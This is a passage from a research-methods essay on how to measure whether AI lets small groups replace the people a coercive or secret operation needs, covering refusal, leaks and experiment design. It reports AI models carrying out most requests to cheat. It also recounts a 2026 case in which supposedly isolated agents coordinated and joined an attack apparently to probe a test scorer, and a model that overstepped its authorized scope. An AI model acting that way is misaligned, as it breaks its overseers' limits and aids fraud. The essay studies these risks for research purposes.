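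This contamination can make uplift look much larger than it is. In an invented example, teams work on 20 published cases and 20 new ones. Teams without AI solve 8 of each. Teams with AI solve 18 of the published cases and 10 of the new ones. AI seems to multiply success by 1.75 over all 40 cases (28 against 16), but only by 1.25 on the new ones.

Researchers could check whether a model is answering from memory by asking it the question without the evidence and seeing whether it still answers correctly. Lermen and colleagues could not rule out that their models had seen some of the forum posts in training. But the models did much better when they had more time to reason, which suggests memory was not the whole explanation.

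Using new cases solves this problem, but investigating a real person can harm someone who has done nothing wrong, either by exposing the person the team was looking for or by misidentifying a stranger. Lermen and colleagues limited this danger by mostly using people who had already revealed their identities and by splitting one person's posts into two artificial profiles. They also withheld their code and data. Any experiment on identification should do the same and publish success rates without the steps that produced them.

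Consent makes such a test easier to justify. Volunteers could let teams search for agreed facts about them, and researchers could delete everything afterwards. But people who volunteer may be less private than those who refuse. Their relatives and friends, who have not consented, may appear in the photos and posts that the teams find.

Staged cases avoid more of these problems. *Frontier Financial Judgement* (2026) tested 14 AI agents on invented company news, so that a web search was unlikely to reveal the answer. The best agent got every label right in only 52 per cent of 82 cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 did about equally well on the invented news, but GPT-5.4 raised false alarms on 7 per cent of the surrounding real articles and Claude on 35 per cent. A staged investigation therefore needs plenty of irrelevant material so that researchers can notice a team that suspects everyone.

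Researchers could invent a bribery case, hire actors to appear in its photos and videos, and put everything in a closed archive with thousands of unrelated documents. Teams of five with AI, and unaided teams of five, fifteen and thirty, would have a week to establish who paid whom. Judges would count correct findings and false accusations separately and record everyone's hours. The archive would be tidier than the real internet, so the results might overstate how well teams would do there. But nobody outside the experiment could be identified by mistake, and neither the AI nor a search engine would already have the answer.

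## Refusal by people and by AI systems

People willingly deliver aid, sell soap, trace photographs and knock on doors for a candidate they support, so an experiment using any of these four proxies would record almost no refusals. To measure coalition substitution, researchers need to know whose cooperation an operation depends on, how likely each person is to refuse, and whether AI can take their place.

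### One official in ten thousand hours

Suppose a government orders an unlawful operation that takes 10,000 person-hours. Ten of those hours are the work of a treasury official who has to approve the spending and would refuse. If AI does only her job, the labour-saving factor is 10,000/9,990, or 1.001, which no experiment could distinguish from 1, but the operation goes ahead. If AI instead did 9,000 hours of other people's work and she kept her job, the factor would be 10 and she would still stop the operation.

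The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment also did a small but essential part of the work. They were essential because few people had their skills, whereas many people could approve a payment, and the official matters only because she can refuse.

With more people, the effect of replacing them depends on how many of them could have stopped the operation. If k people must all cooperate, and each independently refuses with probability r, the chance that nobody refuses is

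$$P = (1-r)^k$$

If an operation needs the cooperation of 20 people, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of getting all the cooperation it needs is 12 per cent. If AI replaces 15 of them and always obeys, that chance rises to 59 per cent. Replacing 15 people whose cooperation was never essential could save just as many hours but would leave the chance at 12 per cent.

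The AI might also refuse. But if copies of one model fill all 15 posts, they will probably all respond the same way, so there is closer to one chance of refusal than 15. If that chance is 50 per cent, P is about 30 per cent. If 15 people each had an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing, they would almost never all comply.

Real officials don't decide independently. One refusal can encourage others, and a clerk may go along because everyone else has. A leader can also replace an official who refuses with someone more willing, so r should count only refusals that stop the operation. Both k and r have to come from historical research because the proxies don't provide them.

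### Human and AI agents told to cheat

The experiments that come closest to testing refusal use harmless games. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and AI models respond when told to cheat. In the first game, a person sees a die roll and reports the result, earning from one cent for reporting a one to six cents for reporting a six.

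The researchers had 390 people write instructions for reporting ten die rolls on their behalf, one set for a human agent and one for an AI agent. The writers then stated which reports they had wanted, and the researchers classed an instruction as a request for full cheating if its writer had wanted a six every time. Another 975 people each carried out four of the instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out the same ones. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents by matching the writer's wishes, so refusing to cheat cost them money.

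In the second game, which concerned tax, people earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their income. The Red Cross received 35 per cent of what they reported, and full cheating meant declaring nothing. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, gives the rates at which agents carried out requests for full cheating.

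| Agent | Die game | Tax game |
|---|---|---|
| People | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 61% |

Human and machine agents both complied with honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time, so the human agents were not simply careless. The difference also remained when the instructions written for people and for machines were swapped.

Köbis and colleagues then tested four models on 55 requests for full cheating in the die game. Meta's Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98 per cent. GPT-4's rate differs from the one in the table because this test used only instructions written for machines and sampled the answers differently. In the tax game the models complied less often, but complying was still each model's most common response.

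If an operation needed three people to agree, and each independently complied 42 per cent of the time, all three would agree about 7 per cent of the time. A model with GPT-4's rate in all three posts would comply from 80 per cent of the time, if its decisions were independent, to 93 per cent, if they were identical. A twofold difference between one person and one AI agent can thus become more than tenfold over a short chain of approvals.

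These rates don't carry over to a ministry, where people might refuse more or less often. The human agents were paid a few cents to follow a stranger's note. An official who refuses an order may lose her job or go to prison, so real officials might comply more often. But the worst outcome in the games was a smaller donation to charity, and people might refuse far more often if an order would hurt somebody they could see. The agents in the games also had no colleagues and no one to whom they could report a dishonest instruction.

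### What leaders ask for

Replacing subordinates with AI may also change the orders that leaders give. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, 597 people reported their own die rolls or delegated the reports to a simple program. About 95 per cent of those who reported for themselves were honest. The share was about 75 per cent among those who had to write an explicit rule for each number, and about half among those who chose example data to train the program. Of those who only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, had similar results.

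The dial exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the researchers counted every setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. The experiment also didn't test giving a human agent a vague goal, as a manager can do with an employee. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for about as much cheating from human agents as from AI agents in the die game. In the tax game, they wanted human agents to declare 85 per cent of their income and AI agents to declare 83 per cent.

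The evidence that people give more unethical orders to machines than to other people is therefore weak, but there is much stronger evidence that they cheat more when they don't have to spell out the cheating. An official who receives a vague order has to work out the unlawful step herself and may balk at it. An AI system may take that step without the leader or anyone else having to describe it.

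### Safeguards against cheating

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether a short message could stop the models from cheating. One version was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity. Another said that misreporting the die roll was dishonest. The strictest said that the model was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". The researchers put each message either in the system prompt, which the model's operator writes and users normally don't see, or at the end of the user's instruction.

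The messages reduced cheating overall, but mainly in GPT-4, which refused most requests under all six arrangements. The three newer models still complied with most requests in the die game unless the strict prohibition came at the end of the user's instruction. In the tax game, the task-specific reminder had no clear effect in the system prompt, while messages at the end of the instruction made every model except Llama mostly honest.

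People who want to cheat are unlikely to add a prohibition on cheating to their own requests. A provider could add one automatically, but it would have to foresee the specific kind of cheating, which is feasible for a die game and much harder for the work of a government. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the models of late 2026 would refuse. A model's readiness to refuse can also change between versions while its skill stays the same, so experimenters need to measure the two separately.

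### From a small lie to a serious crime

Laboratory cheating would be a useful stand-in for misconduct outside the lab if the same people did both. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, tested this with 279 public transport passengers in Lyon. They recruited most of the passengers getting off trams and buses, choosing people without a monthly pass. Each participant rolled a die in a sealed cup that only they could see into and reported a colour worth 0, 3 or 5 euros. Staff then offered a day pass in exchange for the participant's used ticket, which revealed who had travelled without one.

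The best colour should come up a third of the time. Passengers with a ticket reported it 45.8 per cent of the time and those without a ticket 63.7 per cent. Suppose nobody lies to earn less, and let s be the share of people who report the best colour whatever they roll. Then the share of such reports is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}s$$

This gives an s of about 19 per cent for passengers with a ticket and 46 per cent for those without, so fare-dodgers as a group clearly lied more.

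The die is much less useful for judging an individual. Excluding 35 people recruited at the office where passengers pay fines, 42 per cent of participants had no ticket. The figure was 50 per cent (65 of 130) among those who reported the best colour and 32 per cent (37 of 114) among the rest. Someone who took a report of the best colour as a sign of fare-dodging would be wrong about half the people who reported it.

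People who had just paid a fine reported the best colour 43 per cent of the time, about as often as passengers with a ticket. Either the fine had made them more careful or people who pay their fines are more honest than other fare-dodgers. Some passengers without a ticket who claimed never to dodge fares lied about the die but behaved honestly in a game about bus tickets, where the researchers could have checked their choices. People who expect someone to check may therefore appear more honest in an experiment than they are elsewhere.

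Other comparisons of the same people's behaviour inside and outside the laboratory have given mixed results, and some found no clear correlation. There is especially little evidence about serious offences. Dai and colleagues summarize a study in which prisoners' dishonesty in a coin-tossing game was correlated with their offences in prison, but they note that many of the prisoners' crimes had little to do with dishonesty. *External validity of a laboratory measure of cheating* (2020) compared cheating by 303 young people in Czech detention centres with records of acts such as aggression, truancy and petty crime. Those acts are more serious than not paying a fare but far less serious than helping to overthrow a government.

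Dai and colleagues chose fare-dodging partly because its stakes are about as low as those in laboratory games, which makes the two easier to compare. The low stakes also limit how far their result extends, because a person's willingness to lie for 5 euros may not predict his willingness to hurt anyone. Someone who would never lie for money may take part in violence because he believes the cause is just.

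Giving in to temptation also differs from obeying an order. The fare-dodging passengers cheated for themselves, whereas an official who receives an unlawful order must decide whether to do wrong for someone else. An honest clerk might obey out of conscientiousness. The agents in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues were closer to the official's position, but the fare-dodging research doesn't validate their behaviour as a measure of obedience to unlawful orders, because nobody told the passengers to cheat. A better validation would compare how often people follow dishonest instructions in a game with how often they have followed improper instructions at work.

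### Adding refusable instructions to a proxy

Researchers could make the proxies somewhat more informative by giving participants something to refuse. In the mock relief depot, a supervisor could tell some clerks to record deliveries that never happened and offer them a bonus for doing so. Judges would count how many clerks complied, refused, delayed or reported the supervisor. AI clerks would receive the same instruction. Researchers would have to tell participants beforehand that some instructions might be improper. This warning would probably make them more suspicious than ordinary employees, but it would avoid deceiving them about the nature of the study.

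Refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, so detecting a modest difference would require large groups. Detecting a fall in refusals from 50 to 40 per cent would take about 390 people per group, by the formula used earlier for elections. Detecting a difference as large as the one between people and GPT-4 in the die game would take fewer than 20 per group.

Such an exercise would measure refusals of minor fraud, so using its refusal rate as r for a coup would be a mistake. It could still show which conditions make refusal more common. For instance, if people refused much more often when they knew what an instruction was for, then dividing work into small pieces that hide its purpose would reduce refusal even without AI, and attributing the whole reduction in an experiment to AI would be wrong.

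### When a model refuses

AI refusals can make a proxy task overstate uplift. A model may help with an election campaign but decline the corresponding work for the target operation, so anyone who depends on that model would gain less from it than the proxy suggests.

Suppose AI speeds up a function by a factor of m, but refuses a share ρ of the work, which people then have to do by hand. The labour-saving factor for the function becomes

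$$m' = \frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/m}$$

If m is 10 and the model refuses 40 per cent of the work, m′ is 2.2. At that refusal rate, even an infinitely fast model couldn't raise m′ above 2.5. In the earlier example, where desk work takes up half of the operation's hours, refusing 40 per cent of that work would lower R from 2.9 to 1.9.

A less capable model that never refuses could be more useful to the group. If it speeds up desk work by a factor of 6 instead of 10 and is otherwise the same, R is 2.6. A group that can choose its model will want the best one that cooperates, so an estimate based on the average refusal rate across all models understates what the group could do. People seem to choose this way. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let participants select an agent after seeing its past die reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a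 fully dishonest one if it was a machine.

Refusals would constrain a small outside group with an ordinary subscription more than someone who can run an unrestricted model. Forethought worries most about office-holders and AI company leaders, who are also the most likely to obtain such a model. Refusal tests may also overstate how well safeguards work in practice, since most participants with AI in the computer-based biology trial had no difficulty getting past them. An experimenter could therefore treat the proxy result as an estimate for a user with an unrestricted model and lower it for other users according to measured refusals.

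Researchers can measure refusals by AI systems more directly than refusals by people. They can't order real officials to take part in a coup, but they can give a model a request that a coup plotter might make, record whether it refuses, and discard the answer. The AI side of coalition substitution is therefore one of the few parts of the target that they can test without a proxy.

Most of what is known about refusals concerns requests unrelated to seizing or keeping power, and the findings below give no refusal rate for requests to help someone do either. Köbis and colleagues describe the safeguards of leading closed models as strong but imperfect against requests for things like hate speech and advice on crime. They also cite studies in which the same models often produced misleading medical information or malicious code when asked.

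Requests for help with coercive or clandestine operations may be harder for a model to recognize than hate speech, because much of the work looks ordinary. A request to rank civil servants by reliability could come from a personnel department or from someone planning a purge. A good test would pair each illegitimate request with a legitimate one that needs the same work. A model that refused 60 per cent of the illegitimate requests and 55 per cent of the legitimate ones would mostly be reacting to the topic. An honest government would also find it of little use and would have a reason to replace it with a model that refused less.

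### AI that follows the law

Law-following AI is a proposal to build AI agents that obey the law even when the person in charge tells them not to. Longview Philanthropy calls this a minimum defence against mass misuse in the economy or government. Its request for proposals also invited designs for systems that would let AI working for a government report illegal requests. If law-following AI worked, it could replace officials without removing the check they provide when they refuse illegal orders.

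Refusal by AI systems might be a stronger check than refusal by people in some respects. An AI system has no salary or family for a leader to threaten, and if one copy of a model refuses an order, the others probably will too. The models cheated less in the tax game than with the die, which slightly supports appealing to legal norms, but most of the requests to cheat still succeeded. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a tax setting may evoke well-known real-world norms, though they didn't test this.

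The harder problem is deciding what counts as unlawful. Longview Philanthropy asks what a model should do with an order that looks valid but that it predicts a court would later strike down. A model that refuses is acting on its own prediction of the ruling, while one that obeys may cause irreversible harm before the court rules. A model might also receive an order that is lawful in its own country but breaks international law or helps concentrate power. Leaders who control the legislature could change the law first, and a model that strictly follows the law would then help them.

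Another objection, on democratic grounds, is that an AI company that decides which government orders its models will refuse gains a kind of veto over elected officials. This is tolerable for flagrant crimes, which nearly everyone agrees should be refused, but much less so for disputed questions of constitutional law. The proposal is therefore most convincing for clear cases, such as an order to fire on peaceful protesters. It would do less against a gradual seizure of power in which each step has a plausible legal justification.

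None of this helps if the leader can switch to a model without the restriction. Government use of AI would have to be limited to law-following models, and someone outside the leader's control would have to check which model is running.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

The fear of coalition substitution depends on AI workers doing what their leader wants. Two cases from 2026 make that doubtful. The first is the July attack on Hugging Face, which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of 1,200 AI agents and had supposedly isolated them from one another. They nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly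 to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

In the other case, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorized. This is a news report about unpublished tests, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model overstepped.

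A coercive group with agents like these would have to supervise them, which adds to c, the extra hours in the recombination formula. A clandestine group would also risk exposure if an agent contacted an outsider without permission.

But exceeding instructions is different from refusing them. A treasury official who won't approve an unlawful payment stops the operation, whereas an agent that breaks into another company's systems while pursuing a score has gone further towards its goal than anyone asked. We can't count the roughly 500 agents that did not join the attack as refusals either, because they may have had no opportunity or no use for it. Exceeding instructions makes AI less dependable for a group seeking power, but it doesn't restore the protection that human refusal gave the public.

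A model could both carry out improper orders and do things that nobody ordered, so experimenters should record the two failures separately. Legitimate tasks are well suited to measuring unordered actions, since judges in a mock depot or campaign could count how often an AI agent spends money, opens a file or contacts someone without permission.

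## Adding secrecy and opposition, and combining several proxies

A coercive or clandestine operation would be harder than a mock depot or a mock campaign, where people can phone anyone, trust most of what they hear and go home in the evening. Even so, the labour-saving factor from a legitimate task may not be an upper bound on what AI could save in the real operation.

### Why a proxy does not give an upper bound

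If an opponent makes a task harder, we can't tell from that alone whether AI will help more or less with it. Suppose 50 per cent of unaided teams and 80 per cent of teams with AI complete a task when unopposed. If an opponent reduces those shares to 10 and 40 per cent, AI multiplies the chance of success by 4 instead of 1.6. If the shares fall to 40 and 45 per cent instead, AI's advantage almost disappears.

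The target also involves work that the proxy doesn't, because of opposition and the lack of lawful services, but coercion and ignoring the rules can remove other work, such as persuasion and getting approvals. In an invented example, approvals that AI can't speed up take 300 of a legitimate task's 1,000 hours, and AI does the rest ten times as fast.

| Work | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Labour-saving factor |
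|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate task | 1,000 | 370 | 2.7 |
| Same work without the approvals | 700 | 70 | 10 |
| No approvals, but 500 hours of vetting that AI can't shorten | 1,200 | 570 | 2.1 |

The legitimate task understates the savings in the second row and overstates them in the third, so researchers have to work out the direction of the error separately for each function.

Vaccaro and colleagues give another reason harmless tasks may understate the danger. Research on helpful uses of AI measures the average improvement for typical users, but the risk of misuse depends on the most that a determined person could achieve.

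### Fewer people, fewer leaks

Secrecy makes a small headcount valuable in a way that the labour-saving factor doesn't record. If N people know a secret for t years, and each independently has a yearly probability p of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

$$L = 1-(1-p)^{Nt}$$

If each person has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking, the probability of a leak within a year is 87 per cent for 200 people and 5 per cent for five. For a three-month operation, the probabilities are 39 and 1 per cent.

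The risk of exposure depends on how many people know about the operation and for how long, not on how many hours they work, since someone who works on it for an hour may know about it for a year. An experiment should therefore record headcount and calendar time as well as person-hours. Replacing people with AI halfway through would protect secrecy less than never recruiting them, because those who leave still know about the operation and may resent losing their jobs.

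AI can also create new ways for a secret to get out. If the AI provider's records added a 10 per cent yearly chance of exposure, the five-person group's risk would rise from 5 to 14 per cent.

### Grimes's model of conspiracies

The 1 per cent is an invented figure. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the real one in order to judge whether the huge conspiracies in popular conspiracy theories could have stayed secret. He used three American scandals that insiders had exposed:

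- PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme (up to 30,000 people, 6 years)
- the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left men with syphilis untreated (up to 6,700 people, 25 years)
- the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests (up to 500 people, 6 years)

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time each scandal came out. This gave yearly leak rates per person from about 4 in a million for PRISM to 245 in a million for the FBI. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 per cent risk of exposure.

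The benefit of a small group depends heavily on which rate is right.

| Yearly chance that one person leaks | Leak within a year, 200 people | Leak within a year, 5 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (invented) | 87% | 5% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes's highest) | 4.8% | 0.12% |
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest) | 0.08% | 0.002% |

At Grimes's lowest rate, a leak is so unlikely even among 200 people that cutting the group to five makes little difference. A rate of 1 per cent per person per year is probably too high for willing participants. At that rate, the 370 or more reporters on the Panama Papers would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of keeping their secret for a year.

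Grimes's formula differs from the one above:

$$L = 1-e^{-t\left(1-(1-p)^{N}\right)}$$

He uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks per year. In a large group the average is higher, because several people may leak. For 200 people who each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, his formula gives a first-year risk of 58 per cent instead of 87, and it can't give more than 63 per cent for a group of any size. For five people the error is negligible.

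The results also change with the unit of time. In 2016, Grimes calculated that a secret shared by 714,000 drug company employees would take 3.17 years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counted in weeks and got 45 for 886,640 employees at almost the same leak rate. The 24 per cent increase in employees is too small to explain the drop.

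A separate error affected the equations for groups whose size changes. They allowed the chance that a secret had already come out to fall over time, which is impossible, as a reader pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016). Grimes replaced the equations in *Correction* (2016). His main conclusions assumed groups of constant size, so this error did not affect them.

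The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only three very different conspiracies, all of which had been exposed, and that nobody can count those that stayed secret. If nine programmes like PRISM had stayed secret for every one exposed, the leak rate would be about a seventh of Grimes's estimate. But Hagen also criticizes Grimes for counting the staff of whole institutions, most of whom knew nothing. If only 1,000 of the 30,000 people at the National Security Agency knew about PRISM, the leak rate would be thirty times as high. Grimes acknowledged both problems and thought the true rate was probably higher than his estimate.

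Hagen also takes up an objection by the philosopher M Dentith that the people who exposed the three scandals were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for instance, revealed fraud at the FBI laboratory but had taken no part in it. A small group with AI would therefore get the full benefit of its size only if it worked apart from other people, because five people inside a large ministry would still have thousands of colleagues who might notice something.

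Hagen adds that a conspiracy needs to stay secret only until it achieves its aim. A group seizing power might not mind if everyone found out afterwards. Ross concludes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments from leaks can't rule out small conspiracies that don't need more members. Until now, a small group that wanted to run a large operation has had to recruit. If AI removed that need, the risk of leaks would protect the public much less.

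### What participants can agree to

Researchers can add some opposition and secrecy to a legitimate task if everyone involved consents. Such an exercise can measure how much work concealment causes and how easily outsiders notice it, but it can't measure the yearly leak rate. A thousand people taking part for two days add up to about 5.5 person-years, so even if each person had a 1 per cent chance of leaking each year, we would expect only 0.05 leaks.

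In a mock relief depot, a rival team could have a budget for closing roads and sending false requests, within agreed limits. This would add back an opponent who adapts and force the depot's team to check the information it receives. The rival team still couldn't arrest or frighten anyone, and the contest would end at a scheduled time. The rival team's access to AI also matters, because a method that works against a team without AI may fail against one with the same AI system. Because the two teams affect each other, each contest gives only one independent observation.

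To add secrecy, researchers could give half the teams a harmless fact to conceal, such as which village will receive a special consignment. Observers would then judge which teams had a secret, using only what an outsider might see, such as orders and public posts. Because only half the teams have one, guessing at random or suspecting everyone would be right half the time. Having to conceal something would restore limits on whom a team can ask and what it can write down. But participants who were discovered would lose a bonus, not their freedom, so they might be more careless or take bigger risks than real conspirators.

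Researchers should publish only how often observers detected the activity, so that they don't spread ways of avoiding detection. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep access-controlled registers for study plans that could help people cause harm. Such a register would suit this part of the experiment.

Actors could play unreliable partners, such as suppliers who deliver late, give wrong information or fail to appear. Researchers would choose at random who fails and when, and would refuse to settle disputes. Teams would then have to do some of the checking and supervision that courts and contracts usually make unnecessary. The actors would be following a script, though, so nobody would let the team down out of fear or conscience, and researchers would need a separate test of people's willingness to refuse.

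Adding all three at once would show whether AI's benefit changes, but not which addition changed it. Testing them separately requires many more participants, because detecting whether an effect differs between conditions takes about four times as many as detecting the effect itself, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

### One experiment on two proxies

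The mock depot with real boxes and the invented bribery case in a closed archive would pair well because the depot is mostly physical work and the archive is nearly all desk work.

1. Researchers recruit existing departments of about thirty people, because thirty strangers would coordinate badly and make the small teams look better than they are. By lot, some departments take part whole and others supply five people, also drawn by lot.
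2. They create four conditions for each task: five people with ordinary tools, five people with AI, AI alone, and thirty people with ordinary tools. AI can't lift boxes, so in the depot its "alone" condition has five workers who follow its instructions and decide nothing.
3. All the human teams get the same preparation time, and those with AI spend part of it practising with the system.
4. Each team works for two days on different cases of similar difficulty. On one day, chosen by lot, it faces a rival and unreliable partners. Every rival has the same tools. Half the teams in each condition also have a secret to keep on both days.
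5. Judges who don't know which condition a result came from count correct deliveries or findings from a fixed list.

The main outcome would be person-hours per correct result, including time spent instructing the AI and checking its work. Researchers would also record the hours spent on each function, errors, actions the AI took without permission, how many people knew the secret, and how often observers detected it.

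These measurements separate the effect of AI from the effect of having a small team. If h is the number of hours per correct result, then

$$\frac{h_{30}}{h_{5+\text{AI}}} = \frac{h_{30}}{h_{5}} \times \frac{h_{5}}{h_{5+\text{AI}}}$$

Suppose teams of thirty need 2 person-hours per correct finding, unaided teams of five need 1.25, and teams of five with AI need 0.5. The overall factor is 4, the product of 1.6 from the smaller team and 2.5 from AI. In two eight-hour days, the team of five with AI would produce 160 correct findings and the team of thirty would produce 240. The smaller team would need an overall factor of 6 to match the larger team's output.

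The archive trial should come first so that researchers can use its results to predict the depot's. Suppose AI speeds up desk work in the archive by a factor of 5 and coordination by a factor of 2. If the depot's hours are 20 per cent desk work, 15 per cent coordination and 65 per cent physical work, the recombination formula predicts that AI will reduce labour there by a factor of only 1.3. Researchers would register this prediction before the depot trial, along with its range of error and the results that would count against the method. Following the 2026 guidelines, they would also list in advance how the experiment could go wrong, such as participants ignoring the AI or trying less hard because they have it, and how they would notice.

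The recommendations on sample size conflict. The guidelines recommend a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI, so that false alarms don't set a precedent. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95 per cent chance of detection at the usual significance level of 0.05. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes 27 teams per condition under the guidelines (with the usual 80 per cent chance of detection), 26 under Vaccaro and colleagues' recommendation, and 40 to meet both the 0.005 level and the 95 per cent chance of detection.

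With 28 teams per condition, the two tasks would need 2,380 participants. Paying them £12 an hour for 16 hours each would cost about £457,000, not counting the cost of rivals, actors and judges. The guidelines advise planning for effects of only 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when the likely effect size is unknown. To detect an effect of 0.4, the teams of thirty alone would need about 5,000 people per task, so a realistic experiment would have to state that it could miss moderate effects.

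To show that teams of five with AI match teams of thirty without it, researchers have to decide beforehand how close counts as a match and test for that. Failing to find a difference wouldn't prove that the teams are equal. If teams' output typically varies by a quarter of the average, 28 teams per condition could reliably show only that the small teams' output comes within about 17 per cent of the large teams'.

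### Control groups and changing models

"Ordinary tools" is harder to define now that search engines and office programs include AI. Comparison with a control group that has no AI measures the whole contribution of AI, while comparison with one that has everyday AI tools measures what a newer system adds. The first comparison is better for testing whether five people can replace an organization of the past. The guidelines recommend giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control group, so that researchers don't credit the AI with the benefits of better software.

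Some control teams may still use AI secretly. In the example above, if a fifth of the unaided five-person teams did so and worked as fast as the AI teams, the control group's average would fall from 1.25 to 1.1 hours per finding, and the measured effect of AI would fall from 2.5 to 2.2. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested lending participants restricted laptops, scheduling the groups at different times, and offering an amnesty afterwards to people who admit using AI. Under the guidelines, the main analysis should keep every team in its assigned group, and a second estimate should cover only the teams that followed the rules. When the concern is misuse, the second estimate deserves at least as much attention, because cheating in the control group lowers the measured uplift.

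Models can also change during a study. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that the same model began refusing many more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Such a change would be especially damaging in a two-task experiment, because if it happened between the archive and depot trials, it could look like a difference between the tasks. Researchers should have the provider guarantee a fixed version, including its safety filters, or store a copy of an open model. They should also run all the conditions of a task over the same weeks, so that an unnoticed change affects them equally.

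Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting each new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and repeating the human trial when the prediction crosses a threshold. Such predictions require uplift results for many models, and this experiment would provide a result for only one.

Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. Most of the individual practices, such as random assignment and judges who don't know which condition they are scoring, have a long record in other fields.

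### Reading the results

| Result | What it would support | What it would not support |
|---|---|---|
| Five people with AI match thirty on both tasks | Small teams with AI can replace larger ones across quite different kinds of work | Five people could replace three hundred, or get unwilling people to cooperate |
| They match thirty in the archive but not in the depot | AI saves desk work, and physical work limits the total | Applying the archive's factor to an operation that needs people on the spot |
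| Five people without AI also match thirty | The task didn't need thirty people | Any claim that AI replaced the other twenty-five |
| AI alone does as well as five people with AI | The people added little on this task | AI could run an operation without people to give it access, money or authority |
| AI saves less labour on days with a rival and unreliable partners | Results from friendly tasks overstate savings when a team faces this kind of opposition | An estimate of the effect of police or an army |
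| AI saves more labour on those days | The friendly task did not give an upper bound | AI would help more against every opponent |
| Observers detect small teams with AI less often | Small teams with AI leave fewer visible traces in this exercise | A real group would be less likely to leak |
| No clear difference between teams with and without AI | Effects outside the confidence interval are unlikely for this model and these users | AI gives no uplift, or a later model would give none |

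Even a clear result would need repeating. The guidelines cite evidence that when researchers repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences, the effects are typically less than half as large as in the originals.

### When the two proxies disagree

If AI sped up work by a factor of 2.5 in the archive and 1.3 in the depot, the results would be consistent as long as researchers had predicted 1.3 from the depot's mix of work. They would conflict if AI sped up the same function by very different amounts, such as record-keeping by a factor of 6 in the archive but only 1.5 in the depot.

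Researchers should first check whether chance, a change in the model or a difference in the participants' skill could explain the gap. If none of these does, "record-keeping" may be too broad a category. Clerks in an archive can work through documents at their own pace, while clerks in a depot may have to wait for someone to count the boxes. Each factor would then apply to a different kind of record-keeping, and their average might not fit either kind.

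A third task can help decide between them. Researchers could use each factor to predict how much time AI saves on a company's old invoices and payroll queries, then measure the actual saving. The factor that gives the better prediction would deserve more weight for similar record-keeping, though its proxy might still be the worse guide to persuasion or planning.

If the disagreement remains, researchers should report results for the target using both factors. Suppose record-keeping takes 30 per cent of the target's hours and AI does everything else twice as fast. The overall labour-saving factor is then between 1.8 and 2.5. If record-keeping takes only 5 per cent of the hours, the range narrows to between 2.0 and 2.1. In that case, measuring another function would be a better use of money than settling the disagreement.
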